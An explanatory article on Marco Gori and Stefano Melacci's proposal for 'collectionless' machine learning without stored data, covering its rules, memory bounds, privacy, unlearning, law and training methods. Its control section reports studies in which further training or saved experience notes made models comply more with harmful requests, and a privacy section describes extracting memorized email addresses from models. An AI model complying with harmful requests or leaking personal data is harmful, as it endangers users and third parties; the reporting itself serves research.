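# Collectionless Artificial Intelligence: Marco Gori and Stefano Melacci's proposal for machines that learn without storing data

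## What the paper proposed and what its rules forbid

Collectionless artificial intelligence is a proposal for machines that learn from experience as it arrives and keep no record of it. Marco Gori and Stefano Melacci, computer scientists at the University of Siena, set it out in a position paper that they posted on 13 September 2023 and revised two days later. Most current machine learning depends on a data collection, a stored set of examples that a learning program can revisit, such as labelled images or a crawl of the web. In *Collectionless Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gori and Melacci asked whether machines could gain intelligent skills without one, as animals seem to. They expected such machines to be better for privacy and to weaken the control of the companies and governments that hold the most data. They called their position "purposely extreme".

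Gori and Melacci propose restrictions on how an agent may learn, give reasons for accepting them, and describe a few tests for agents that follow them. The paper contains no new algorithm or experiment. An agent here is a program that receives input from its surroundings over time, acts or predicts, and can change as it does so. Gori leads Siena's artificial intelligence laboratory and did early work on graph neural networks, which process data arranged as nodes and links. According to the biography that accompanies his talk *Collectionless AI and Nature-Inspired Learning*, the name of that field comes from a paper he published in 2005. Gori and Melacci (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of the proposal in *Position Paper* two years after the preprint.

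### How machines usually learn

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train one, a program feeds it an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A single step achieves very little, so the program usually goes through the whole collection many times, in shuffled order. Shuffling matters because many learning methods assume that examples are independent draws from one unchanging source (abbreviated "i.i.d."), and a shuffled collection comes close to that. Developers then measure the result on a test set, made up of examples held back from training, and put the network to use. The largest models go through pre-training, a long first training on a very large collection, before anyone adapts them to a particular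 job.

A camera, by contrast, produces a data stream, which is data that arrives in order over time. Each frame is nearly identical to the one before, and something seen once may never appear again. Online learning means updating a model on each piece of data as it arrives. Continual learning is the research field that studies models that keep learning new things without losing old ones, and its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting.

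Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, illustrate forgetting with handwritten digits. A network learns to tell 0 from 1, then trains on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Without a countermeasure, its accuracy on the earlier digits drops almost to zero because the network ends up predicting only the latest pair. Each training step adjusts the weights to fit the current digits without preserving the values that worked for the earlier ones.

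The most common remedy is replay, in which the program keeps some past examples in a buffer and mixes them with the new ones at every training step. Gori and Melacci would forbid this buffer, which restores a small shuffled collection inside the stream. Cossu and colleagues describe replay as by far the most popular approach where new classes keep appearing. Researchers use a fixed-length replay buffer even in online continual learning, where data arrives a few examples at a time and storing the full history is not allowed.

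### Where the question came from

The idea began in computer vision. In 2015, *En Plein Air Visual Agents*, by Gori, Lippi and colleagues, described agents that label the contents of a video as it plays and learn from people who name things on the screen. The agents learn from the moment they start, with no clear division between training data and test data, so the paper proposed that people watch them work and score them from 0 to 5. The name "en plein air" comes from painters who worked outdoors.

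More than 40 users rated five agents on four video sources, among them a Donald Duck cartoon and a webcam in the laboratory. The basic agent scored 3.16. A version without the motion constraint, which keeps a label attached to a patch of the picture as the patch moves, scored 2.55. Another agent watched *The Aristocats* for a few minutes a day over about three months while supervisors added new labels. The scores are opinions from a small and partly expert audience, and they are better evidence that the motion constraint helped this design than that the grading method works.

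By 2021 Gori, Melacci and three co-authors had turned the idea into a challenge to computer vision researchers to build machines that learn to see by living in their own visual surroundings, without a visual database, while people teach them through speech and pointing. The 2023 paper extends the challenge to machine learning in general. It starts from the premise that learning in nature happens without accumulating collections of data. Gori and Melacci offer this as an observation and cite no neuroscience for it. Animals certainly keep no archive of raw sensory input, which makes the premise worth exploring but doesn't settle how much of a particular experience a brain retains and revisits.

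Gori and Melacci find a second precedent in symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit facts, logical rules and search, which they consider already "mostly collectionless". A symbolic system may hold a large knowledge base, but people wrote the entries, and the system did not gather them from its surroundings. If machine learning also gave up collections, the two traditions would share the principle that a machine may keep knowledge, as logical statements or as weights, but not a file of events.

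The claim depends heavily on that distinction between knowledge and events, which can't be made by logical form alone. A program that adds a fact such as "the front door opened at 9:40" to a database every time the door opens is symbolic, but it is also recording a stream. So the claim holds for a theorem prover or a chess program, but not for a symbolic system that logs what happens around it.

### The three rules

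The collectionless principle says that an agent must process data as it arrives and may not record the stream, or the sequence of its own internal states, for later use. Gori and Melacci break it into three "rules of the game":

1. "Data collections are banned." An agent may go through a collection only as a sequence, one item after another, and must process it online. It may not store the collection for later training.
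2. "No permission to store temporal information coming from the sensors for subsequent usage." The agent has to work with what is available at the moment of processing. It may buffer only O(1) sensor data.
3. "No permission to store temporal information developed in internal representations." The agent may not keep sequences of patterns taken from any part of its own internal state, again with an O(1) allowance.

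Without rule 3, an agent could easily get around rule 2. It could throw away every video frame, save the network's compressed version of each one, and train on the saved versions at night. Rule 3 is worded a little carelessly, since it concerns internal states but its allowance repeats the phrase "sensorial data" from rule 2. The natural reading is that one limit covers both the data and the internal states.

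An agent under these rules still has a memory, consisting of its weights and a current internal state that it overwrites as time passes. Gori and Melacci want the agent to develop its own way of remembering, one more abstract than a recording.

### What the memory bound allows

Computer scientists use O notation to describe growth, such as how much memory an algorithm needs as more data arrives. If n samples have arrived so far, an algorithm that keeps all of them needs O(n) memory, so a stream twice as long takes twice the space. More generally, an algorithm may store O(f(n)) samples, where the function f describes how storage grows with the stream. A collectionless agent may use only O(1) storage, which means its storage stays under a fixed limit however long the stream runs.

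A colour camera with a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels and three bytes per pixel produces frames of 921,600 bytes, a little under 1 megabyte each. At 25 frames a second, that is 23 megabytes of raw data a second, or about 2 terabytes a day. An agent that stores everything needs another 2 terabytes every day, whereas an agent with a one-frame buffer needs less than 1 megabyte however long it runs.

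The O(1) bound is stricter than the norm in streaming machine learning, a related field that builds fast learners that use few resources, for data such as sensor readings. Cossu and colleagues say that memory in that field should grow at most sublinearly, that is, more slowly than the stream. A program that kept √n frames would meet this requirement. With the same camera, it would hold about 1,470 frames (1.4 gigabytes) after a day and 28,000 frames (26 gigabytes) after a year. The O(1) bound rules out such a program because its memory use never stops growing.

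On the other hand, O(1) does not specify a size. A buffer of ten million frames, fixed in advance, takes 9.2 terabytes and holds more than four days of video, yet it meets the bound just as a one-frame buffer does. The bound therefore cannot prevent an agent from keeping a collection. Only the wording about later use can, and it is harder to apply.

### Buffers, replay and the one-sample test

A replay buffer of 1,000 frames is the plainest example. It takes less than a gigabyte and never grows, so it meets the bound. Its whole purpose, though, is to bring old sensor data back for further training, and rule 2 forbids exactly that. (Some replay methods keep a set number of examples for each class. If new classes keep turning up, those methods break the bound too.)

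A sliding window is a milder case. The agent holds the last few frames and drops the oldest as each new one comes in. Gori and Melacci tolerate this as a "degenerate" instance of what they have in mind. They write that it is not their main interest, though it might help in the transition to the agents they want. They also tolerate ordinary image classifiers, whose answer about the current picture does not depend on their earlier answers, and they use the same word for them.

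A window and a replay buffer can be the same size, and an agent with a ten-second window uses a frame nine seconds after it arrived. The window and the buffer differ in how long the data stays, which the paper doesn't limit, and in what the agent does with it, which the paper limits only loosely.

Gori and Melacci's own 2015 agents fit awkwardly with rule 3. Each one described regions of the video as lists of numbers and stored those descriptions in a graph, up to 10,000 of them in the basic version and 20,000 in a larger one. The agent added a new description only if it differed enough from everything already there, and when the graph was full it discarded entries that it had seldom matched. Although the store was limited in size, the agent used the internal representations in it for later learning, which looks like a breach of the rule. A defender could reply that rule 3 refers to sequences,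 that nobody could play the video back from a pool of typical patterns, and that sorting experience into types is the kind of organization that Gori and Melacci hope for. The rule's wording supports either reading. Users gave the agent with the larger store a lower score, 2.47, but Gori and colleagues suspected that its other settings needed adjustment, so the result is poor evidence that storing less is better.

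The 2023 paper also describes a test that allows almost no buffering. An agent receives a signal, such as a piece of music, for a while and then must keep producing it indefinitely without further input. It may hold only a fixed number of samples at any moment. Gori and Melacci call the task Extreme Collectionless Signal Generation when that number is one. In a harder variant, the agent hears a guitar and a piano together and must then play one of them alone.

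A pure tone is enough to show the difficulty. The wave passes through half its peak height once on the way up and once on the way down, so a single sample does not determine the next. Two consecutive samples do, for anyone who knows the frequency: if each step advances the wave by an angle ω, then

$$z_{k+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,z_k - z_{k-1}.$$

With one sample, the agent has to carry the missing information in its internal state. This reveals a weakness in the test. A network with enough internal units could copy the last sample into the first unit, the sample before that into the second, and so on, which amounts to keeping a buffer. Rule 3 presumably forbids this, but the designer of a learning network does not choose what its units come to represent, and compliance would be hard to check.

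In 2023 Gori and Melacci knew of no learning agent that could generalize under the one-sample limit, although they thought nature offered plenty of examples. *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casoni, Guidi and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, still listed learning long-term dependencies online, without stored data, as a significant challenge.

### Language models

Today's language models break the third rule even when they are not training. Most are transformers, a design that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In every layer the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and it keeps them so as not to repeat the work for each new token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference*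 (2026) explains. For a text of s tokens, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

$$B(s) = 2\,L\,n_{kv}\,d_h\,w\,s,$$

where L is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads in each layer (parallel units that each keep their own keys and values), $d_h$ the length of each list, and w the number of bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 such heads and lists of length 128, at 2 bytes per number. That makes 327,680 bytes for every token, 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens, and 328 gigabytes for a million.

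The cache is a sequence of internal states that grows as O(n), so it fails both parts of rule 3. Engineers can cap it by keeping only the most recent tokens. In a comparison in *Tensor Cache* (2026), the full cache of a smaller model grew from about 0.25 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens to 7.75 at 128,000, while the capped versions stayed flat. A capped cache respects the ceiling but is still a list of recent internal states, so it belongs with the sliding windows that Gori and Melacci tolerate. The method that gives *Tensor Cache* its title adds each token's key and value to a fixed-size matrix when they leave the window. The matrix takes up about 0.04 gigabytes and keeps old states only as a blend, which is much closer to what Gori and Melacci want.

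In *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, a survey co-written with Gori and Melacci, Tiezzi, Casoni and colleagues (2024) class transformers as "stateless" models that need the whole sequence at hand and so do not suit continuous online learning. A recurrent network seems the natural alternative because it folds each new input into a state of constant size, and so can obey rule 3 while it runs. But the usual training method, backpropagation through time, breaks the rule by storing the network's intermediate states over the whole input sequence to trace errors back to their origin.

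### Borrowed collections and inherited weights

The first rule allows more than its heading suggests. Agents may use libraries, films and datasets from the web if they take them in as streams and store nothing. Gori and Melacci explicitly allow several passes, just as a person might reread a book or rewatch a film, and add that machines can do this faster than people.

Suppose a company keeps ten million labelled images on a server and streams them to an agent ten times, in a new order each time. The agent updates its weights on each image and then forgets the image. This is ordinary training, with ten passes over a shuffled collection, except that the company stores the data. The agent has followed every rule, even though the collection still exists. The paper's conclusion is stricter than its rules. It describes machines with permission neither to access collections nor to store information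 for offline-style learning, which would prevent an agent from using a library. This conflicts with the rules themselves, which limit what the agent keeps but not what anyone else keeps for it.

Inheritance raises a similar problem. Gori and Melacci encourage "genetic structures", which form over generations of agents, and they introduce the idea right after praising transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) and the pre-training of language models. In *An Introduction to Cognidynamics*, Gori (2024) also connects the reproduction of agents with transfer learning. This suggests that a new agent may start with weights that another agent learned, but neither paper settles whether those weights may come from pre-training on a stored collection. One reason for doubt is that Gori and Melacci complain in the 2023 paper that pre-trained models inherit the biases of the data behind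 them.

If such weights are acceptable, a company's network, pre-trained on a crawl of the web, could count as collectionless from the day it stopped saving its inputs, provided that its working memory also met the third rule. If they are not, each agent must start from nothing or build on earlier agents that themselves learned under the rules.

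## The case against centralized data, on privacy, power and control

Gori and Melacci give mainly political reasons for accepting these restrictions. Their case, which runs through several parts of the 2023 paper, comes down to four steps:

1. Building and using very large data collections takes huge sums, so a few companies and countries control them.
2. This concentration endangers privacy and gives those companies and countries power over everyone else.
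3. Agents that learn on people's own devices would not need such collections.
4. A shift to such agents would therefore reduce both harms.

Gori and Melacci also expect agents that learn without storing data to be easier to control and customize, and perhaps to use less energy. Their argument assumes that such agents can learn well enough to be useful, but even if they can, several of its steps have problems.

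### Data, money and chips

In the 2007 book *Web Dragons*, Ian Witten, Gori and Teresa Numerico compared search companies with dragons, which are magical, powerful and unpredictable, and are wise in Eastern folklore but often evil in the West. The companies gave away very valuable services and became the gatekeepers of the web. Gori and Melacci think language models strengthen the comparison, because companies again offer the best technology and its quality again depends on privileged access to data. They add that a few countries could come to control how the technology behaves, with consequences for education and the military. They give no figures to support these claims.

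Most would-be competitors can get enough text from the open web. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of language models on a public corpus of about 500 billion tokens, filtered from a crawl that anyone can download. They chose that size to suit academics with limited computing power, but still used 200,000 hours of processor time on a cluster of 64 Nvidia chips. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 30 times as many.

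The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that OpenAI uses 10 to 15% of the world total, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, so a newcomer doesn't need to own chips but does need the money to rent them.

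Gori and Melacci's premise fits private data much better than public data. Nobody can download another company's search logs, messages or voice recordings, and these collections also matter most for privacy. But chips, skilled staff and existing customers would still concentrate power if the collections disappeared.

### The trump card

Gori and Melacci admit that giving up stored data looks like a handicap, and call it a "monastic" renunciation. Their "trump card" is that a growing number of small devices, all taking in information continuously, would together process more data than any company could collect. They are probably right about volume. The camera in the earlier example produces about 2 terabytes of raw video a day, so a million such cameras would produce about 2 million terabytes a day.

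The agents would learn less than the volume of data suggests, however. Successive frames are nearly identical, and observations that depend on one another carry less information than the same number of independent ones, as Kavian, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Generalization Gap of Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data*. A million agents with a day's experience each would also have to pool what they learn to get the benefit of a million days' experience.

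Federated learning is an established way to do so. Each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends the changes in the weights to a server, which averages them and sends back the improved model. The raw data never leaves the device. Ordinary federated learning lets each device keep a local dataset and go over it repeatedly, but Kavian and colleagues study a streaming version, in which devices learn from data as it arrives and keep no large local store. They derive a limit on the gap between the shared model's performance on its training data and on new data. Under certain conditions that limit contains the factor

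$$\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{K}},$$

where K is the number of devices. The factor is about seven times smaller for 10,000 devices than for 100, which gives whoever runs the system a reason to sign up as many as possible.

A phone maker could run a collectionless system on every handset it sells and combine what the handsets learn into one model that it owns, even if each handset satisfied the three rules. This is the most serious problem for the claim that collectionless learning disperses power, because the rules limit what each agent stores but don't restrict who may combine what the agents learn.

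Gori and Melacci's partial answer is agents that would send each other short messages suited to the recipient, without needing a central server. Their group later built a network, UNaIVERSE, along these lines. That design would disperse power better than federated learning does, but the collectionless principle doesn't require it.

### What the weights remember

The main privacy example in "Collectionless Artificial Intelligence" is an agent that sees and hears through a smartphone. Processing that data elsewhere gives someone else recordings of the owner's life. When the phone does all the processing and saves no recordings, there are none for anyone to steal, sell or demand in court. This improves the owner's privacy, but the agent's weights may still hold personal information.

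Language models can easily reveal personal data from their training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-J-6B, an older model, was given 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header and produced 374 different real email addresses from its training data.

Wei and colleagues measured what makes a model memorize. They trained pairs of models on the same text, but one model in each pair also received extra passages, including invented biographies, up to 256 times each. These passages made up only 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token training corpus. After 16 exposures to a biography, a model with 8 billion weights, the larger of the two sizes, could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the attacker already knew most of the rest. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

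Models showed little trace of text they had seen only once. Wei and colleagues tried to tell whether a model trained on 500 billion tokens had seen a particular biography once, and their best method scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After 64 exposures, several methods scored 1. Smaller models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training and revealed more of those that appeared only in the last quarter. For the same number of exposures, models also memorized less when trained on the larger corpus.

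If these patterns carry over from text to video, a home agent would barely remember a visitor who came once, and its memory of last year would fade. But its owner's face, voice and routines would recur every day, up to the present, within a small body of experience. Wei and colleagues found the most memorization under these conditions.

Further training can also make a model reveal private data it has already memorized. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers to factual questions that contained no personal data. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people from the archive of Enron, a collapsed American energy company. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 15.5% of the addresses before the training and 37% after it, and the smaller models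 also improved. None of the models produced the made-up addresses included as a check, so the gain came from memory rather than bolder guessing. The experiment covers only one archive and one kind of data, but it suggests that a privacy test at release is a poor guide to what an agent that keeps learning will later reveal.

The best reply is that an attacker can't query a model that never leaves its owner's phone. This holds as long as the agent works alone, but Gori and Melacci want agents to exchange information, and each exchange could leak private data.

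### Deleting a person from the weights

A company that keeps its training data can reliably remove a person's influence from a model by deleting their examples and retraining from scratch, though this is expensive. An agent that stores no data can't do this, so it needs machine unlearning, which tries to change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen that person's data.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that it is not always possible to make a trained model forget examples when the only inputs are the model and the examples to forget. For example, a program might learn a threshold by storing only the smallest positive example. It would learn a threshold of 3 from the examples 3, 5 and 9, and also from 3, 8 and 9. If it then had to forget the 3, the new threshold should be 5 in the first case and 8 in the second,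 but the program has not kept the information needed to distinguish them.

They also calculated how much a program must remember to handle such requests. For n examples drawn from N possible values, ordinary threshold learning retains about log(N/n) bits of information about the data. To honour any request to delete up to m examples, a program must retain at least on the order of

$$m \log\frac{N}{n}$$

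bits. With a million possible values, a thousand examples and up to a hundred deletions, that is roughly 1,000 bits instead of 10. A large neural network may happen to hold enough to manage some deletions, so the result does not rule out unlearning everywhere. It does show that throwing data away can make erasure harder. A collectionless agent is even worse off than the programs in the proof, because it no longer has the examples to forget. The person who wants to disappear from it would have to supply them again.

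Deletion that appears successful may not last. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned about 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it on harmless questions about other authors, worded like the questions it had unlearned ("What is the full name of the author born in...?"). The deleted names came back after a few training steps, because unlearning had mostly suppressed the form of the answer rather than the name in it. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning prevented this in their main test. An agent that keeps learning is bound to encounter sentences that resemble the ones it was supposed to forget.

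Small devices often run models with weights compressed to four bits each, which can undo the deletion of knowledge from a model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which such compression restored up to 83% of the deleted knowledge. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) traces the weakness to a rounding fault in common unlearning software, so engineers may be able to fix this particular problem.

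Differential privacy tackles memorization at the source. During training, the program limits how much any one person's data can change the weights and adds random noise to hide what remains. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set E of possible results, a training method A must satisfy

$$P[A(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in E] + \delta,$$

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Neither the collectionless principle nor federated learning offers any such guarantee about the weights. But the guarantee costs accuracy, and it suits a model that learns from many people. A personal agent that met a strict version for its owner could learn almost nothing about the owner, which would defeat its purpose. For a shared model, federated learning with differential privacy already offers much of the protection that Gori and Melacci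 want, although it leaves a central operator in charge.

### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, limits personal data to what is necessary for a specified purpose, a rule called data minimization, and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. An agent that discards each video frame fits the storage limit well. But the law covers every kind of processing, including collection and use, even when nothing is stored. An agent that watches all day in case it sees something to learn from has no narrow purpose against which to judge what is necessary. It could do worse on data minimization than a program that stores twenty pictures for a particular job.

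The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. This exemption might cover an agent that never leaves its owner's home, but it would be less likely to cover one carried outside on a phone. In the 2014 Ryneš case, decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice held that a homeowner's security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the street.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. This right covers an agent's weights only if they count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. If an agent's weights do count, people can request erasure even though the agent stores no data, and the lack of stored data makes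 the request harder to carry out.

### Control after release

Gori and Melacci argue that most current methods don't guarantee how a finished agent will behave, and that people who only label data miss cues that a teacher who was present would notice. They expect gradual teaching in the agent's own surroundings to make the agent easier to control and better adapted to its user.

This would give the owner more control, but manufacturers and regulators less. They can test one copy of a conventional model and know a good deal about the rest, but agents that learn separately after release soon differ from one another.

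In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two language models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and measured how often the models complied with 240 harmful requests. They then repeated the training with 500 stored safety examples mixed into each task and a penalty for departing from the original model's output on those examples. The table gives averages over the six orders.

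| Model and measure | Before | After three tasks | After three tasks with stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, complied with harmful requests | 52.1% | 68.7% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B, refused harmless requests that looked risky | 13.0% | 4.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, complied with harmful requests | 5.8% | 33.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, refused harmless requests that looked risky | 72.4% | 12.3% | 72.3% |

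Llama's final rate of harmful compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending only on the order of the tasks. Two agents with the same experiences in a different order could therefore end up with very different safety records.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found a similar decline when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. A combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Their remedy, which steers new learning away from the directions in the weights that matter most for safety, kept the score at 85.2. But it too relies on 500 stored examples, plus 200 more for testing. A collectionless agent is not allowed to keep such a set. The rules allow its maker to keep one and stream it to the agent from time to time, but then the agent's safety would depend on a company with a data collection.

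Storing experience isn't safe either. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with fixed weights that saved notes on completed tasks and consulted them later. Notes from harmless tasks made all seven models less safe. For example, the share of harmful web-browsing requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%. Most notes explained how to complete tasks, and few gave reasons to refuse. The problem seems to come with learning after release, whatever form the memory takes.

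In defence of Gori and Melacci, an attentive teacher might have stopped the decline by correcting the models as they learned, but none of the four studies of safety and privacy under further learning tested this. A teacher can have bad intentions, though, and an agent that its owner controls closely will learn those too.

Collectionless agents would also be harder to audit and recall. After an accident, investigators would find no record of what the agent saw or of its internal states. A separate recorder would provide one, but it would create the kind of archive that the principle is meant to avoid. Because Gori and Melacci want agents that can work without an internet connection, a manufacturer might have no way to send a correction.

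These difficulties also weaken the paper's claim that the debate about rogue AI is rooted in the accumulation of data. Rogue AI here means systems that cause catastrophe through misuse or through goals that conflict with people's. Large data collections helped produce the models that people worry about, but an equally capable agent with harmful goals would be just as dangerous if it had learned from a live camera feed instead of a stored dataset.

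### Bias, energy and the hope of a slowdown

Gori and Melacci argue that biased or inappropriate material becomes harder to filter out as a collection grows. An agent that learns in one household will also have biases, though probably narrower ones, and nobody can inspect the data afterwards to find their source. But different agents would have different biases, so no single fault would affect everyone. Gori and Melacci consider this diversity a strength.

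Gori and Melacci concede that "a reliable comparison on energy consumption can hardly be carried out". Collectionless learning would avoid enormous training runs in a few data centres but spread the work over a vast number of devices. If a billion devices each drew one extra watt to learn, they would use a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. Many of them would be learning the same things, whereas a conventional model is trained once and then copied. Gori and Melacci hope that agents could save effort by teaching one another and by asking only for the information they need, but they offer no estimate.

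Gori and Melacci also hope that their proposal will slow the concentration of research on large language models, since collectionless methods will take a long time to develop and could give university researchers a field of their own. This hope is in tension with their suggestion that small devices could outdo the largest data collections, which would give companies a strong reason to hurry. The slowdown also depends on people choosing the more difficult approach while their competitors carry on as before. So far the competitors have sped up, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

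## Whether machines can learn without storing data

The political case assumes that agents can learn useful skills without revisiting old data. Gori and Melacci believe this mainly because animals learn without an archive of what they see and hear. Brains do, however, revisit recent experience.

### What brains keep

The hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories of events, repeats patterns of activity from recent experience during rest and sleep, which neuroscientists also call replay. In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) had volunteers study 15 objects and take a memory test, then scanned their brains while they rested awake. The hippocampus most often replayed the objects that people had remembered worst, and the amount of replay predicted later memory.

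This looks much like a replay buffer, because the hippocampus kept information about each object after it was gone and reactivated the items that most needed strengthening. A brain therefore seems to satisfy the ban on storing sensor data but not the ban on storing internal representations for later use.

Gori and Melacci could answer that replay might accompany learning without causing it, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, researchers gave four rats a brief electrical pulse at the start of each ripple, the burst of brain activity that usually carries replay, while the rats rested or slept after a lesson. The pulses interfered with the rats' fast learning of new associations. But Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does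 not affect memorization of locations*, found no effect when they disrupted ripples in awake rats.

*Nature-Inspired Local Propagation* (Betti and Gori, 2024) allows for some replay by giving an agent small buffers in which it can process recent information backward in time, as a form of attention. Such buffers might cover a few seconds of experience, but probably not the replay that happens during later sleep. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* (Giri, Kaya and colleagues, 2023) found that this replay was weaker in rats kept awake after exploring a new maze. The evidence from nature is much stronger for learning without recordings than for learning without any stored traces of particular events.

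### Why stored data is hard to give up

Shuffling does more than imitate independent draws. In a batch of 256 shuffled images, the peculiarities of single images mostly cancel out, and the average adjustment to the weights is one that helps with the collection as a whole. Neighbouring video frames share their peculiarities. If the adjustments from any two examples have correlation ρ, and each has variance σ², the average over B examples has variance

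$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr).$$

A batch of 256 frames cuts the variance by a factor of 256 when ρ = 0, but by only about a tenth when ρ = 0.9, so the highly correlated batch is little better than a single frame. The network then spends many steps fitting the current scene, which worsens its fit to everything else.

Networks with an internal state have a further problem. A recurrent network computes each new state from the current input and the previous state, $h_{k+1}=f(u_k,h_k,\theta)$, where $u_k$ is the input at step k, $h_k$ the state and θ the weights. The same weights act at every step, so an error at step n may have its cause far back. Backpropagation through time finds the total effect of the weights on the error $L_n$ by adding up their effects at every earlier step:

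$$\frac{dL_n}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial h_n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left(\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_{n-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{k+2}}{\partial h_{k+1}}\right)\frac{\partial f(u_k,h_k,\theta)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The product in brackets carries the effect of step k forward to step n (for the last step, k = n − 1, it equals 1). Computing these terms requires the old states and inputs, so the program stores both. For a network of 1,000 units at 25 frames a second, the states alone take up 8.6 gigabytes a day at four bytes per number. Engineers usually limit the sum to a fixed number of the most recent steps. This caps the memory, but the program can no longer trace an error to anything before those steps.

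An older method, real-time recurrent learning, avoids the storage. It keeps a table of how every weight has affected every unit so far, and updates the table at each step. The table never grows, so the method meets the O(1) bound. But 1,000 fully connected units have a million weights, so the table has a billion entries, and updating it takes about a trillion multiplications per frame. The rules can therefore be met in principle, but a way to meet them with much less computation has been missing.

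### A cost over the agent's whole life

Gori's group looks for one in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest total cost. Melacci, Guidi and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Neural Computation and Learning Over Time*, give the most practical version and call it Hamiltonian Learning. The agent should change its weights so as to minimize

$$\int_0^N e^{\eta t}\left(\phi_t\,L(y_t,\hat y_t)+\tfrac12\lVert v_t\rVert^2\right)dt,$$

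where N is the end of the agent's life, L the error between its output $y_t$ and the correct output $\hat y_t$, and $\phi_t$ a positive number that sets how much errors count at time t. The term $v_t$ is the speed at which the weights change, before scaling, and it penalizes abrupt changes. The constant η, zero or larger, makes later times count more.

Control theory gives each changing quantity a partner called a costate. The costate measures how much a small change in that quantity now would alter the cost of the rest of the agent's life. Writing z for the costate of the neurons' state h, and ω for that of the weights θ, Melacci and colleagues define

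$$H=\phi_t\,L(y_t,\hat y_t)+z^{\top}\dot h$$

and obtain four equations, named after the physicist William Rowan Hamilton:

$$\dot h=f(u_t,h,\theta),\qquad \dot\theta=-\beta\odot\omega,$$

$$\dot z=-s\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial h}-\eta z,\qquad \dot\omega=-s\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}-\eta\omega.$$

A dot means rate of change over time, so f now gives how fast the state changes. The symbol ⊤ turns z from a column into a row so that $z^{\top}\dot h$ is a single number, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and β is a list of positive learning rates. The sign s is +1 in the exact equations.

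The exact solution also needs both costates to be zero at time N, because no future cost remains at the end of the agent's life. The agent can't use this condition, because to find its current costates it would have to work backward from the end through data it hasn't yet seen. If it picks starting values and runs the equations forward, it will reach the required ending "with null probability", as Gori puts it in *An Introduction to Cognidynamics*. The group instead sets the costates to zero at the start and changes s to −1.

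An example from Betti and Gori shows why the sign has to change. Take a single weight w and no data, with a cost that penalizes only the size of the weight and its speed. The best course is to let the weight shrink to zero. The exact equations reduce to

$$\ddot w+\eta\dot w-w=0,$$

where two dots mean acceleration. With η = 1, the solutions combine a part that shrinks and a part that grows like $e^{0.62t}$. Over a long life, the end condition all but removes the growing part. Without it, a weight that starts at 1 with a costate of zero reaches about 350 after ten units of time. The sign change turns −w into +w, and the weight then dies away. It does so more slowly than the best solution, though, and swings past zero on the way. The method has exchanged an unstable calculation for a stable one that solves a different problem.

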